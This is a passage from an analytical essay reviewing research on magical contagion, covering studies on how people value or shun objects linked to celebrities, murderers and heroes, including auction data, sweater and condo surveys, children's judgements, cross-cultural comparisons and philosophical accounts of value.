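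| What participants learned about the artist | He wore the coat | He designed the coat |
|---|---|---|
| Very moral, or evil and in prison | 2.24 | 2.26 |
| Perfectly healthy, or has a contagious lung disease | 4.36 | 0.77 |

The artist's disease made a large difference only if he had worn the coat, while his wickedness mattered just as much whether he had worn it or only designed it. Stavrova and colleagues treat this as evidence against association, because a coat designed by a sick artist should also be an unpleasant reminder of him. But people feel sorry for someone with a lung disease and angry with someone evil, so thinking of the sick artist may not be unpleasant in a way that spoils a coat. The experiment didn't measure how participants felt about him.

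Their music experiments are better evidence against association. In one, 228 people heard a minute of drumming while reading a newspaper story about either a man who had risked his life for a stranger or a man convicted of a school shooting. If they believed that the man in the story had composed the music, they liked it much less when he was the killer (3.19 against 4.68 out of 9). If the story had nothing to do with the composer, it made no detectable difference. So reading about a murderer while music plays is not enough to spoil the music. But association could still explain these results, because believing that a man wrote a tune connects him to it far more firmly than reading about him while it plays.

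In another experiment, 192 people heard 20 seconds of drumming, then chose between another 20 seconds by the same composer and 40 seconds by someone else, so switching composers took more time. When the composer was a murderer, 72% chose the longer piece, against 36% when he was a hero. The researchers also ran a study in Tanzania, where 230 university students rated a piece of music. They would pay an average of 196 shillings (about 10 US cents) if the composer was a convicted murderer, 418 if they knew nothing about him and 1,360 if he was a humanitarian. A few very high offers distorted these averages, and after correcting for them, the researchers found no significant difference between offers for the humanitarian's music and the unknown composer's. The negative effect, at least, extends beyond Americans.

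People may be reluctant to hear a murderer's music for ordinary reasons. They may not want to enjoy something by a man who killed children, or may hear violence in drumming they would otherwise have found lively. Stavrova and colleagues respond that participants answered privately and that, for the coat, the money went to the shop. Their strongest evidence is from a sweater experiment, in which only people who thought the sweater contained a lot of its maker's or wearer's essence valued it less because of his wickedness. But the researchers measured this belief partly by asking how strongly the sweater reflected the person's "sense of self". Someone strongly reminded of the designer by the sweater would probably say that it did, whether or not they thought anything had passed into it.

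### Early copies

The copy of the Beatles' *White Album* with serial number 23 sold for $13,750 in 2012, and number 1 sold for $35,000 a year later. In *Closer to the Creator*, Smith, Newman and Dhar (2016) explain such prices by "temporal contagion", in which an object made earlier seems closer to its creator and so to hold more of the creator's essence. They combined sales records with five laboratory experiments. In a summary for general readers, Dhar, Newman and Smith report that low numbers sold for more across nearly 8,000 eBay sales. The effect held far into the run of about three million copies, with number 850,000 worth more than number 950,000.

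The preference seems to reflect more than a liking for small numbers. When serial numbers did not follow the order of production, people preferred the earlier product to the one with the lower number. Numbers made no difference when the source was a company rather than a person. People who approved of Barack Obama valued low numbers on Shepard Fairey's 2008 "HOPE" poster of him more than people who didn't. Beliefs about quality or market value reportedly did not account for the preference.

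These findings fit a theory about closeness to a person, but the idea of "essence" adds little to the explanation. Dhar and colleagues write that the effect "seems to require only a symbolic association with a valued individual", which is close to a definition of the rival account that contagion was supposed to improve on. The result for companies is also awkward for the theory. *Contamination without contact* cites earlier work by Newman and Dhar in which people preferred goods from a company's original factory because they seemed to carry its essence. A company can therefore pass on its essence through a place but apparently not through a date, and the theory doesn't explain why.

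### Human data in an AI system

*The effects of human training data (HTD) explanation on purchase intention* (Dharmaputri, Nyilasy and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea furthest so far. The researchers reasoned that people resist AI products because machines seem to lack human qualities, so telling buyers that a system learned from human data should make them feel that some human essence had passed into it, and make them keener to buy. They call the link between the system and the people whose data trained it "symbolic contact". They ran four experiments between November 2022 and October 2023, so the answers reflect attitudes to AI at that time.

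| Product | People | Told about human data (1–7) | Not told (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 195 | 3.72 | 3.21 |
| Self-driving car, repeated | 298 | 3.71 | 3.66 |
| Ready-made meals | 273 | 4.67 | 4.54 |

In the car experiments, participants imagined crossing a road as the car drove at them, and half learned that its AI had trained on how millions of real drivers would react. This raised the wish to buy the car only in the first experiment. The reported p-value of .029 is correct only for a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of an effect in the other direction. The usual two-sided figure is about .057, just short of significance, but the difference became clearly significant after the researchers adjusted for gender and attitudes to AI. There was almost no effect in the larger repeat or in the experiment on meals.

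Dharmaputri and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Participants chose between pairs of overlapping circles labeled "Human" and "AI" to show how much human essence was in the system. In the second and third experiments, people who had heard about the human data chose more overlap, and people who chose more overlap were keener to buy. This indirect effect was tiny, at most about 0.15 of a point on the 7-point scale, and in the meals experiment it fell just short of significance after adjusting for attitudes to AI. It may also have little to do with essence, because people who have just read that a system learned from millions of people can choose a larger overlap simply to match what the text said.

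The fourth experiment compared companion robots for old people trained on real care workers with robots trained on best practice. Information about the care workers seemed to put off people who already trusted AI very highly (above 8.24 on a 9-point scale), but the overall pattern was not significant (p = .08). To explain the weak results, the researchers suggest that some people see the humans in the data as good and others see them as flawed, so positive and negative contagion cancel out. That could be true, but it makes the theory compatible with a rise, a fall or no change, so none of the four experiments could have counted against it.

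### What contagion predicts once touch is optional

Reviewers have mostly accepted these wider cases. Huang, Ackerman and Newman (2017), in *Catching (Up with) Magical Contagion*, conclude that essence can transfer without physical contact, and that more kinds of essence can transfer than psychologists first thought. Morales, Dahl and Argo (2018), in *Amending the Law of Contagion*, go further and propose a general theory in which contact is neither necessary nor sufficient. Nemeroff and Rozin (2018), in *Back in Touch with Contagion*, list the question among the theory's current conceptual issues.

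Contact was what distinguished contagion from association. In the 2011 experiments on celebrity sweaters, the evidence for contagion was that more touch raised the value of an admired person's sweater. Suppose a fan will pay extra for a jacket that a singer wore (contagion by contact), one that hung beside her on the tour bus (proximity), one she sketched (intention) and the first one off the production line (time). The association account predicts the same behaviour, since all four jackets call the singer to mind. If every link between a person and a thing can carry essence, then "people think her essence is in it" adds nothing to "it is connected with her and they like her".

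In the wider findings, some links had an effect and others did not. A wicked designer could taint an object, but a diseased one could not. A murderer spoiled music he had written but not music that happened to be playing. Early copies gained value only when their numbers reflected when they were made. A crude version of association, in which any pairing is enough, predicts none of these differences. They don't require a transferred essence either. They would all follow if people care who made a thing, when, and what kind of person the maker was. This would be history-dependent valuation, which needs no belief about what is inside the object.

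To differ from the other explanations, a theory of transfer has to predict what would block or undo the transfer. The contact version predicts that gloves and sterilizing should reduce the effect and that replacement parts should not inherit the value. Some of these predictions have held up, at least in part. For cases without touch, Stavrova and colleagues distinguish a "contact" model, in which essence behaves like something that rubs off, from an "extended self" model, in which a designer's work is part of who he is. They guess that washing a coat designed by an evil man should do little to help, that turning it into something with a different purpose might help, and that a design he labored over should be worse than one he made quickly.

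Nobody seems to have tested these guesses. An experiment could tell some people that an evil man wore a coat and others that he only designed it, then offer them the coat washed, remade into a bag, or unchanged. If washing reduced aversion more for the worn coat and remaking reduced it more for the designed one, that would be a good reason to keep two theories of transfer. A reminder account could still explain why remaking works, because a bag looks less like his coat, but it would also have to explain why remaking worked less well on the coat he wore.

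## How large the effect is in money and how it varies between people

Estate sales allow a rough test of whether contact adds value. One owner's forks, necklaces and wall decorations are sold together, and the owner must have handled some of them far more than others. If contact adds value, the things an admired owner touched most should sell furthest above the auction house's estimates. The test is rough because bidders can't choose between otherwise identical items, such as a coat that a man wore and one he only designed.

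### Three estate sales

George Newman and Paul Bloom tested this prediction in *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*. They collected the sale prices of 1,297 objects from the Kennedy estate, 288 from the actress Marilyn Monroe's, and 489 from the home of the financial fraudster Bernard Madoff and his wife, Ruth. Auction houses rarely know what an owner touched, so three people who had not heard the hypothesis rated how much contact each object had probably had with its owner, from 1 to 8. In Smithsonian magazine's examples, a fork would score high and a wall decoration low. Bidders presumably make similar guesses. Newman and Bloom checked whether the raters' scores predicted how far the sale price exceeded the estimate.

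The more contact the Kennedys or Monroe had with an object, the further its price rose above the estimate. For Bernard Madoff's belongings, more contact went with slightly lower prices relative to the estimate. Contact had no effect on prices for Ruth Madoff, whom people see as neither good nor bad, according to domain-b.

Summaries of the study usually give the direction of these effects but not their size, and even a small effect can be statistically significant in a large sample. In a sample of 1,297 objects, a correlation of about 0.055 passes the usual 5% test, but a factor with that correlation accounts for only 0.3% of the variation in prices. For 489 objects, the threshold is about 0.09, or just under 1% of the variation. Matthew Hutson, a science journalist who wrote a book on magical thinking, told the Yale Daily News that he had expected a larger effect for both Madoff's and Kennedy's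 things.

Contact made no difference for objects that sold for more than $10,000, most of which were jewelry. This is weak evidence for Smithsonian magazine's inference that magical thinking fades when people make serious investments, though the inference may be right. People wear their jewelry, so these objects probably all had high contact ratings, and a rating that barely varies can't predict much. Grouping objects by final price also sorts them by the outcome the analysis is trying to explain. A cheap object passes $10,000 only if bidders go far above its estimate, as they did for the Kennedy footstool and tape measure, so the group includes cheap objects that sold far above their estimates whether or not their owner touched them much.

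### What the sale records cannot exclude

The analysis depends on how auction houses set their estimates. Sotheby's left the Kennedy name out of many of its estimates, so the gap between estimate and price there includes much of what the name added. If a house had instead raised all its estimates by the same proportion to allow for fame, comparisons within the sale would still work. They would be less reliable if it raised estimates more for clothes and jewelry because it expected fans to want those, since the gap would then capture only the demand the house had failed to foresee. Hutson thought auction houses should take contagion into account, since they consistently misjudged the final bids. If they did, the correlation would disappear, although bidders would care about contact as much as before.

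Dividing prices by estimates creates a different problem. Suppose fans will pay $500 extra for anything Kennedy owned, whether or not he touched it. A $50 hairbrush then sells for $550, 11 times its estimate, and a $5,000 chest of drawers for $5,500, 1.1 times its estimate. Small personal things tend to have low estimates and a lot of contact, so contact would predict a higher ratio even if no bidder cared about contact.

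Wilkinson reported that people spent more on jewelry than on furniture at the sales of well-liked owners, but a buyer can wear a necklace, carry it home and show it to friends, and few buyers have room for another sofa. A necklace is probably also a stronger reminder of its owner than a sofa is, so the association account would predict the same difference in spending.

The Madoff sale is the best answer to these objections. If small personal things always beat their estimates, Bernard Madoff's should have too, but they did slightly worse than his other things. Distaste for used goods could explain this, since the sale included bed linens and clothes, according to SBS's *The magical law of contagion*, but then Ruth Madoff's personal things should also have done worse, and they didn't. This comparison is more informative than the Kennedy result alone because it holds the sale, the seller and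 the household constant. However, Bernard's effect was slight and the couple's 489 objects were divided between them, so the difference between husband and wife could easily be chance.

Newman said that buyers believe the celebrity's essence has passed into the object, and that the pattern reflects more than a stronger association with things the celebrity touched often. The sale records can't show this, and his evidence for it is the sterilized sweater experiment in the same paper.

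Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis with other estate sales. The closest thing is a 2022 study of London houses by Ayton, Weiss-Cohen and Barson, cited in passing in *Investigating children’s valuation of authentic and inauthentic objects* (Hartley, Colbourne and colleagues, 2025). After a house received a blue plaque commemorating a famous former resident, its price rose by £128,500, or 27%, more than the prices of neighbouring houses. The sum is large, but the percentage is small compared with a tape measure that sold for 70 times its estimate. Comparing price rises also removes the effect of lasting differences between the houses, such as a better view. But a plaque tells every future buyer about the famous resident, so people could have paid more because they expected a higher resale price, even if they didn't care what the resident had touched.

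### Paying to avoid a murderer's sweater

Auction records show what the most eager bidders paid. *Head versus heart* examines whether ordinary people would give up any money to act on their magical feelings. Between 1994 and 2002, Rozin and his colleagues gave questionnaires to students at the University of Pennsylvania and to 152 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia.

Participants imagined spending three hours alone in their room wearing a new sweater that had been thoroughly laundered after a convicted murderer wore it for a day. They were randomly assigned to rate the experience from −100 to +100, with an unworn sweater at 0, to say how much they would pay to avoid wearing it, or to choose between it and the unworn one. In a later version, participants considered a holiday condo that a murderer or a man dying of tuberculosis had rented two months earlier. Those asked about money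 gave the highest rent they would pay, given that an equivalent condo was available for $350 a week.

The table gives the percentage of people who showed no magical effect. These people rated the object no lower, would pay nothing to avoid it (or would pay full rent for it), or did not prefer the alternative. Each percentage is based on 29 to 84 people.

| Object | Rating | Choice | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
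| Murderer's sweater, students, January 1994 | 18% | Not asked | 52% |
| Murderer's sweater, students, March 1994 | 23% | 11% | 57% |
| Murderer's sweater, jurors, 2002 | 17% | 13% | 66% |
| Condo a murderer rented, students, 1996 | 31% | 34% | 38% |
| Condo a man with tuberculosis rented, students, 1996 | 25% | 33% | 61% |

About four in five people would feel worse wearing the murderer's sweater, but more than half would pay nothing to avoid it. Different people answered the two questions, though 32 students gave both a rating and a money answer, two months apart. Each judged two sweaters, the murderer's and one with "convicted murderer" printed on its label, giving 64 pairs of answers. In 20 pairs only one answer showed a magical effect, and in 19 of those it was the rating.

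The sweater result is one of the better-replicated findings in this literature, although the same team ran all the replications. The condo result is less consistent. With the murderer, the gap between money and ratings was only 7 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of about 30.

Rozin and his colleagues think that people will readily admit to a silly feeling but are embarrassed to spend money on it. They suggest that people may follow a rule against paying to avoid feelings they consider irrational. The odd result is that someone will not pay even a trivial sum to avoid three hours they expect to be unpleasant.

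However, part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted effects. A rating of −5 counts as a magical effect, and so does a slight preference for the other sweater, but a payment counts only if the feeling is strong enough to be worth some money. More people would therefore show "no effect" on the money question even if talk of money did not change how anyone felt. The condo question partly avoids this problem, because anyone who minded at all could rent the equivalent condo for $350 and had no reason to offer as much for the other. The gap nearly vanished for the murderer's condo but was 36 points for tuberculosis, so this explanation is incomplete too.

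People's money answers were quite consistent but only weakly related to how bad they expected to feel. Among 19 people who answered the money question twice, the correlation between their answers was .89, compared with .61 for 19 people who gave two ratings. Among the 32 people who answered the money question and also gave a rating, the correlation between the two was only −.24. The correlation should be negative, since people who expect to feel worse should pay more.

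### What purchases reveal

Most people's feelings about wearing a sweater would depend on who had worn it, but most of these payments don't reflect that. Market prices can reflect even less of these feelings. Suppose ten identical condos are for rent, a murderer once stayed in one of them, and ten people want a condo. If five of the ten people don't care about the murderer, one of those five can take his condo at the full $350, and the others never have to consider it. All ten condos rent for the same price, although half the renters would have been unhappy in the murderer's.

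Auctions distort prices in the opposite direction, because there is only one of each object and a few keen bidders can set a high price, even for things that most people would hate to touch. SBS reports that Craig Gottlieb, a military-antiques expert who was selling some of Hitler's possessions, said individual collectors buy most of these things and museums buy few. How much a person's past contact changes a price therefore depends partly on how many objects there are for each buyer who cares, which has nothing to do with psychology.

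Ratings are imperfect too. A person who dislikes the murderer's sweater but won't pay to avoid it may have decided, on reflection, that the feeling isn't worth spending money on. His rating would then reflect only the discomfort, and his payment only the decision. Rozin and his colleagues also acknowledge that imagined reactions don't perfectly predict real ones. They had found "a moderate degree of congruence" between the two in cases like the cockroach in the juice. When they asked students to perform some disgusting acts months after a questionnaire about them, the students' reactions matched their earlier answers only somewhat.

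Money may also inhibit magical thinking less when the buyer has a respectable reason to pay. Refusing to wear a clean sweater is hard to justify, but a bidder at the Kennedy sale could tell himself he was buying a piece of history or making an investment.

### Who cares most

In the sweater studies, roughly one person in five rated the murderer's sweater no lower than the new one. Rozin and his colleagues found that people who minded the murderer's sweater most also tended to mind the one with the printed label, which no murderer had touched. The correlations between the two ratings ranged from .46 to .75 across four samples, the last of which used condos instead of sweaters, so the two reactions shared about a fifth to a half of their variation. Some of that must come from how people use a scale, since someone who favours extreme numbers will give them to both sweaters. The .61 correlation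 over two months suggests that the sensitivity is fairly stable, but with 19 people the true figure could be anywhere from about .2 to .8.

These measures concern aversion, and a different trait seems to matter for attraction. In *The need to belong motivates demand for authentic objects* (2016), George Newman and Rosanna Smith linked the value people put on authentic objects to their need to belong, meaning how much they want acceptance and close ties with others. An authentic object is one with a real connection to the person, place or time that makes it special, such as a guitar the star played. One possible explanation, described by Hartley and colleagues, is that owning a celebrity's things stands in for a relationship with the celebrity.

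A different set of researchers has since found a similar link in *Could sensitivity to object authenticity be developmentally delayed in autism* (2022), where 41 autistic and 89 neurotypical adults answered questions about pairs of objects, one more authentic than the other. In both groups, people with a higher need to belong wanted to own the objects more, and owning the authentic ones in particular made them happier. The autistic adults knew as well as the others that authenticity raises an object's price, but authenticity influenced their answers somewhat less, and they were generally less happy to own things.

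A link between the effect and the need to belong doesn't favour contagion over other explanations. A lonely fan might want a singer's sweater because he feels some of her is in it, or because it reminds him of her and makes him feel less alone. Both studies of the need to belong would get the same results under either explanation.

### Children and their heroes

Children have had much less time than adults to learn that film stars' clothes are expensive, so their reactions can show whether people need that experience to value an object's past. Hartley and colleagues tested 67 children aged 5 to 11 at schools in Ormskirk, England. The children gave each object either one gold star or five instead of a price, because the younger ones might not understand prices. The owners were fictional characters whom nearly all the children classed as "goodies" or "baddies", and the researchers left out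 any character a child didn't recognise.

The children first compared famous characters' things with similar things belonging to ordinary people, such as Captain America's shield and "my brother's shield". The older half of the children (average age about ten) gave more stars to the heroes' things, and the younger half (about seven) showed no reliable difference. Villains' attractive things got fewer stars than ordinary people's at every age. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical child would give five stars to an ordinary person's attractive object about 72% of the time and to a villain's about 27% of the time. Ratings of heroes' and villains' attractive things differed by 1.18 standard deviations, which is very large. For unattractive things, such as a chewed carrot or an empty sweet wrapper, the difference was only 0.34.

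The next game tested whether children cared more about who owned an object or what it was made of. Spider-Man's rubber mask was about as popular as "my cousin's gold mask". Younger children leaned toward expensive materials and older ones toward heroes, but neither preference was statistically significant. When the cheap object belonged to a villain, children clearly preferred the expensive one.

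Only the last game tested contact. The children saw two identical pictures of an object, such as Harry Potter's glasses, and were told that he had worn one pair once and the other never. A single wearing by a villain lowered the value in both age groups, while a single wearing by a hero made no significant difference in either, although the likelihood of giving five stars to something a hero had worn rose with age. This pattern resembles the negativity bias in adults, but newness may also partly explain it. Children usually prefer new things to used ones, so a hero's touch would have to outweigh the loss of newness, while a villain's touch and the loss of newness both lower the value.

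The younger children also gave more stars to heroes' unworn belongings than to villains', while the older children treated the two alike. For the younger children, belonging to a bad character seems to have been enough to make an object less appealing. *Putting your money where your self is* describes similar findings by Diesendruck and Perez (2015), who observed that children don't clearly separate objects from their owners' moral qualities and may see the objects as physical expressions of a person's character. Children seem to start paying attention to touch itself later.

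It is well established that many children value famous people's belongings. Several earlier studies found this, including one in which children preferred a celebrity's possession to an exact replica. The result for villains is less secure. In a 2020 study by Hartley and two colleagues, children aged 5 to 8 valued villains' things *above* ordinary people's. Hartley and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the children in the newer study were two years older on average. But in the newer study, ratings of villains' attractive things did not change reliably with age, which counts against that explanation, although only 18 of the children were 5 or 6. The evidence that contact affects children's valuations comes from one study. In that study, 66 of the 67 children played the contact game, and they had just played the other games in the same 15-minute session.

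### The United States and India

Nearly all the adults in the experiments so far were Americans. Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, compared 241 adults from the United States and India, recruited online. Participants imagined that physicists had built a machine that makes a perfect copy of any object. Each person judged one object and its copy: a famous artist's painting, a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. They estimated the dollar value of the original and the copy, and rated how much they would like to own each and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers combined these answers into one score from 0 to 100.

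| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Painting | 75.8 | 38.5 | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

Americans valued Kennedy's sweater 50 points above its copy, while Indians valued it only 11 points above, a difference that was not significant. The contrast between the countries was similar but smaller for the painting, and not significant for the bone and the rock. Indian participants therefore cared whether an object was the original, but they cared less when a particular person made it special.

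Because Indian participants might not care about Kennedy, Gjersoe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 609 new people, using a sweater that had belonged to each participant's favourite living celebrity. The difference between the countries remained but was much smaller. Calculated from the published F statistics, the partial eta squared for the country difference fell from 0.28 to 0.07 for the sweater and from 0.13 to 0.05 for the painting. This time, Indian participants valued the original sweater significantly more than the copy. The difference between countries has been replicated once, by the same researchers.

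The cause of the difference between the two countries is less clear. The researchers attribute it to individualism, which is usually higher in the United States than in India, but they did not measure how individualist their participants were, and the countries differ in many other ways. The American market for celebrity memorabilia is also larger, and the repeat asked only for estimates of monetary value. Americans may have known better what such a sweater sells for, as the market-demand account would suggest. Much of the difference also came from the copies. Indian participants valued the copy of the painting 18 points higher than Americans did and the original only 6 points lower, so they may have been more accepting of a perfect copy as well as less impressed that the artist had painted the original.

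Weaker belief in contagion probably doesn't explain why the gap in value between a star's sweater and a copy was smaller in India. Gjersoe and colleagues cite a study in which Hindu children aged 4 and 5 in India were more sensitive to contamination than American children and thought it was harder to remove. In another study, Indian adults worried about a wider range of transplants from donors of good or bad character, including skin grafts and pacemakers, while Americans worried mainly about internal organs such as the heart. If belief in contagion were enough to make a star's sweater valuable, the gap should have been wider in India. To pay extra for the sweater, a person also has to care about the particular person who wore it.

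## What a preference for a touched object is about

A fan who bids $200 for a sweater because a singer wore it may want any of four things. He may want a feeling that the sweater gives him, such as the thrill of holding it. He may want something of hers that he believes is still in the sweater, either a trace of her body or a power such as her talent. He may want it simply because she wore it, regardless of how it feels to own or whether anything of hers remains in it. Or he may want the money or admiration that other people will give him for it.

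All four wishes can lead to the same bid, and one person can have several of them. They lead to different choices once something happens to the sweater or the fan learns more about it. The table shows what happens to the premium, the extra value the sweater has because the singer wore it, for a fan who has only one of these wishes.

| What the fan wants | Secret swap for a perfect copy | Sterilization | Ban on resale | Learning that nothing was transferred |
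|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feeling | Stays, if he never finds out | Falls only if knowing about it dulls the feeling | Stays | Falls only if the feeling depended on a transfer |
| A residue or power | Disappears, unless the copy has it too | Disappears if the residue is material, stays if it is spiritual | Stays | Disappears |
| The fact that she wore it | Disappears, though he doesn't notice | Stays, unless he also wants the sweater left as it was | Stays | Stays |
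| Resale or social value | Stays, if nobody finds out | Falls if other people mind | Resale value disappears, social value stays | Falls only if other people learn it and care |

A fan who doesn't know about a swap can't change his bid, so researchers would have to ask him in advance. Suppose he owns a sweater that a celebrity wore, and a dealer offers him $20 for permission to replace it one night with an indistinguishable copy, after which he will forget the conversation. If he only wants the thrill, he should take the money, because he will feel the same afterward, but if he cares whether the celebrity wore it, he should refuse.

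No experiment seems to have tested whether people who prefer a touched object care about its history or only want the thrill it gives them. In the study with the imaginary copying machine, Americans rated Kennedy's sweater far above its copy, but they knew which was which. Knowing that a sweater is a copy spoils the thrill, so the copy would disappoint a thrill-seeker as much as someone who cares about history.

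The evidence is better for the middle columns. Sterilizing an admired owner's sweater and banning its resale each lowered bids, but the two reductions add up to less than a quarter even if they don't overlap. The rest of what people bid must come from the other wishes in the table and the ordinary worth of a used sweater.

Kim and Kim came closest to testing the last column. When they assured people that no particles had touched an object, people's aversion to it weakened but did not disappear. But the assurance covered only particles, so the result is little evidence about a fan who thinks a singer's spirit is in her clothes.

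### Feelings, and stories that nobody has to believe

A sweater that a celebrity wore probably thrills the fan who owns it, but that doesn't show that the thrill is what he wants. A mother feels relieved when her child comes home safe, but what she wanted was the child's safety. If she had only wanted relief, a convincing lie would have satisfied her just as well.

Windsor, in *Keepsakes*, applies a similar thought to objects with private meaning. People keep a wedding dress at the back of a wardrobe or a box of toys in the attic, and might be reluctant to throw them out even if they could never see them again. Windsor has no survey to support this observation, but the reluctance is familiar, and someone who wanted only the feeling such objects give would have no reason for it.

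Windsor still thinks the feeling is a large part of why people value keepsakes, and he explains it by imagination. Someone who holds her grandmother's brooch imagines her grandmother wearing it, and so feels in touch with her. On this account, she needs to believe the brooch was her grandmother's, but she need not believe that anything of her grandmother passed into it. The feeling is then a response to the object's history, so the two are hard to separate in practice.

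Joshua Glenn and Rob Walker's project Significant Objects tested how a story affects an object's price when buyers know the story is fiction. According to the American Alliance of Museums' *On Objects, and Storytelling* (2013), they recruited 100 writers, including the novelists William Gibson and Meg Cabot, to each invent a story about one thrift-store item, such as an ashtray, a coffee mug or a piggy bank. The organizers listed the items on eBay with the thrift-store price as the minimum bid. Every listing carried a prominent notice that the object's significance "has been invented". On the project's website, the organizers report that items bought for $128.74 sold for $3,612.51, about 28 times as much. The average price per object rose from about $1.29 to $36.

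No residue or real past can explain this increase, since the stories were made up and the buyers could read that they were. The winning bidder also received a printout of the story, and the net proceeds went to its author, so people may have been buying a piece of writing or supporting a writer they liked. By the time of the sale, the ashtray also had an unusual history that was true, because Gibson, a known writer, had chosen it as the subject of a story for this project. A fan of his might want it for that reason. The sale therefore doesn't show that buyers of celebrity possessions are also paying for a good story, or that the truth of the story hardly matters.

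Glenn and Walker also didn't sell similar objects without stories at the same time, so nobody knows how much the appeal of an amusing eBay project would have added to the prices by itself. The columnist Aditya Chakrabortty, quoted in Significant Objects' *Press Clippings*, joked that a proper control would suck the blood out of the idea. A useful version would sell some objects with true stories and others with equally good stories labeled as fiction. The difference in price would show how much more buyers pay when a story is true.

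### Skill in a putter and power in a rope

Someone who believes that a source's power passes into an object has a practical reason to want the object. Gelman, Noles and Stilwell (2014) describe a belief, "perhaps implicit", that evil can seep from Hitler into his sweater and make its wearer morally suspect, or that a golf professional's putter can improve the next user's game.

In *Putting Like a Pro* (2011), Lee, Linkenauger and colleagues tested the golf version. They recruited 41 undergraduates at the University of Virginia who played golf and followed the professional tour, and dropped one who turned out to have no golf experience. Everybody used the same putter on an indoor mat. The experimenter told half of them that it had belonged to Ben Curtis, a well-known professional, and spent about 30 seconds describing his recent successes. The other half heard nothing about the putter's past.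 The putter matched the specifications of Curtis's own, so it apparently had not belonged to him.

Before putting, each student looked at the hole from about two meters away and tried to draw a circle of the same size on a laptop. Those who had heard about Curtis drew it 9.60 cm wide on average, and the others 8.75 cm. The hole was 10.8 cm wide, so both groups drew it too small. After three practice putts, each student took ten that counted. The Curtis group sank 5.30 on average and the others 3.85.

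A gain of almost one and a half putts in ten is large, but with only about 20 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly three putts. The experimenter also knew which group each person was in and had just had an encouraging chat about a champion with one group, so the groups differed in more than their beliefs about the putter. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same chat but tell one of them that the putter was only the same model as Curtis's.

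Lee and colleagues did not ask the students whether they thought Curtis's skill had passed into the putter. Lee and colleagues suggest three explanations that don't require that belief: the students may have pictured Curtis's successes, the idea of skill may have been active in their minds, or the putter may have worked like a placebo.

Kramer and Block (2014), in *Like Mike*, report that in a series of studies, touching an object that a high performer had touched made people more confident and improved the performance of those who rely heavily on intuition. They attribute the effect to magical thinking, and their results cast doubt on priming as an alternative explanation. *Literally Touching Greatness Can Increase Your Creativity*, a Pacific Standard article for general readers, adds that handling something a highly innovative person had used could raise some people's creative output, but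 would not help logical types. Kramer and Block say there that theirs is the first paper to show that "specific abilities can transfer through contagion". That wording is misleading, because their own explanation is that the object made users more confident.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either paper, and the closest later work is evidence against their findings. *People generally do not believe in ability contagion* (Hedrih, 2024) describes three studies by Kristan Marchak and her colleagues. In one, 70 children aged 4 to 7 chose between a pen that had belonged to President Obama and one that had belonged to a Mr. Smith, and over 90% chose Obama's. The researchers then handed out the pens at random for a drawing game. Children with Obama's pen did no better than the others and were no more confident. This is a weak test of ability contagion, because Obama isn't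 known for drawing, but it shows that children can prefer a famous person's pen without expecting it to help them.

The other two studies each asked 72 children aged 5 to 8 and 36 adults about pairs of objects, such as Taylor Swift's guitar and a guitar that belonged to nobody famous. When participants could answer "the same", over 90% of the adults still said the celebrity's object was worth more, but they said both would help a player equally. About 60% of the children also thought the two would help equally.

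These answers conflict with the golf study less than they seem to. Adults who deny that a guitar carries talent may still play more boldly on Taylor Swift's, just as people who know that a cockroach is sterile still dislike juice it has touched. But even if the putter result held up, it would prove little about what buyers want. If a golfer wants the putter because it steadies his nerves, he wants an effect that depends on his own belief. A copy with a false story would satisfy him completely, and such a copy apparently satisfied the students in Virginia.

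Wanting a power and wanting a piece of history are easier to tell apart in the trade in criminals' remains. In *Curious afterlives*, Tarlow (2016) describes how Europeans credited a hanged man's hand with healing power, and also collected the skin, bones and skulls of notorious murderers as curiosities. After William Corder was hanged in 1828 for the much-publicized murder of Maria Marten, the rope sold for up to a guinea an inch. A collector needed Corder's rope in particular, whereas any hangman's rope would presumably have served a buyer who wanted a cure. The price doesn't show which kind of buyer paid it, but the collector's motive is clearer in the case of Eugene Aram, a scholar convicted of murder in 1759. A doctor named Hutchinson took Aram's skull from the gibbet, and a later writer explained that he was only "desirous of possessing the skull of so noted a person".

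### Lincoln's pen and Diana's dress

Philosophers have argued over whether it makes sense to want an object for its history alone. A thing has instrumental value as a means to something else, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Its value is intrinsic if it depends only on what the thing is like in itself, and extrinsic if it depends on the thing's relations to others, such as who owned it. A tradition that goes back to G. E. Moore treats final and intrinsic value as the same. On that view, two physically identical sweaters must have the same final value, so a fan who prefers the one a celebrity wore must want it for something else, such as a thrill or a profit.

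Christine Korsgaard's 1983 paper *Two Distinctions in Goodness* separated the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value from the distinction between valuing something as an end and valuing it as a means. As Langton (2007) presents it, Korsgaard thought that moral philosophy had become confused by treating the two as one. One of her examples is a mink coat. People who want one won't accept a plastic parka instead, even if the parka is warmer, so they don't want the coat only as a means of keeping warm. Yet nobody would want it without the surrounding facts about climate, money and status.

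Kagan's (1998) example in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, is closer to the sweater. Kagan suggested that we could reasonably value the pen for its own sake because of what it once did, even though it will not help free anyone else. He thought that the world would lose something of value if someone destroyed it.

The example of Princess Diana's dress comes from Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (2000), where they write that the dress is valuable "just because it has belonged to Diana". They also criticize Korsgaard for confusing where an object's value comes from with which of its features people value. If someone wants a coat only for its softness, the value may come from his desire, which is outside the coat, but the feature he values is in the coat. The dress example doesn't depend on this confusion,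 because the feature people value, having belonged to Diana, is itself a relation to something outside the dress.

They also consider the objection that the dress may be only a means of having some connection with Diana. They reply that the wish for a connection may explain *how* her admirers came to value the dress without being what they value it *for*. They compare the dress to a wilderness, which can matter to people who will never be able to visit it.

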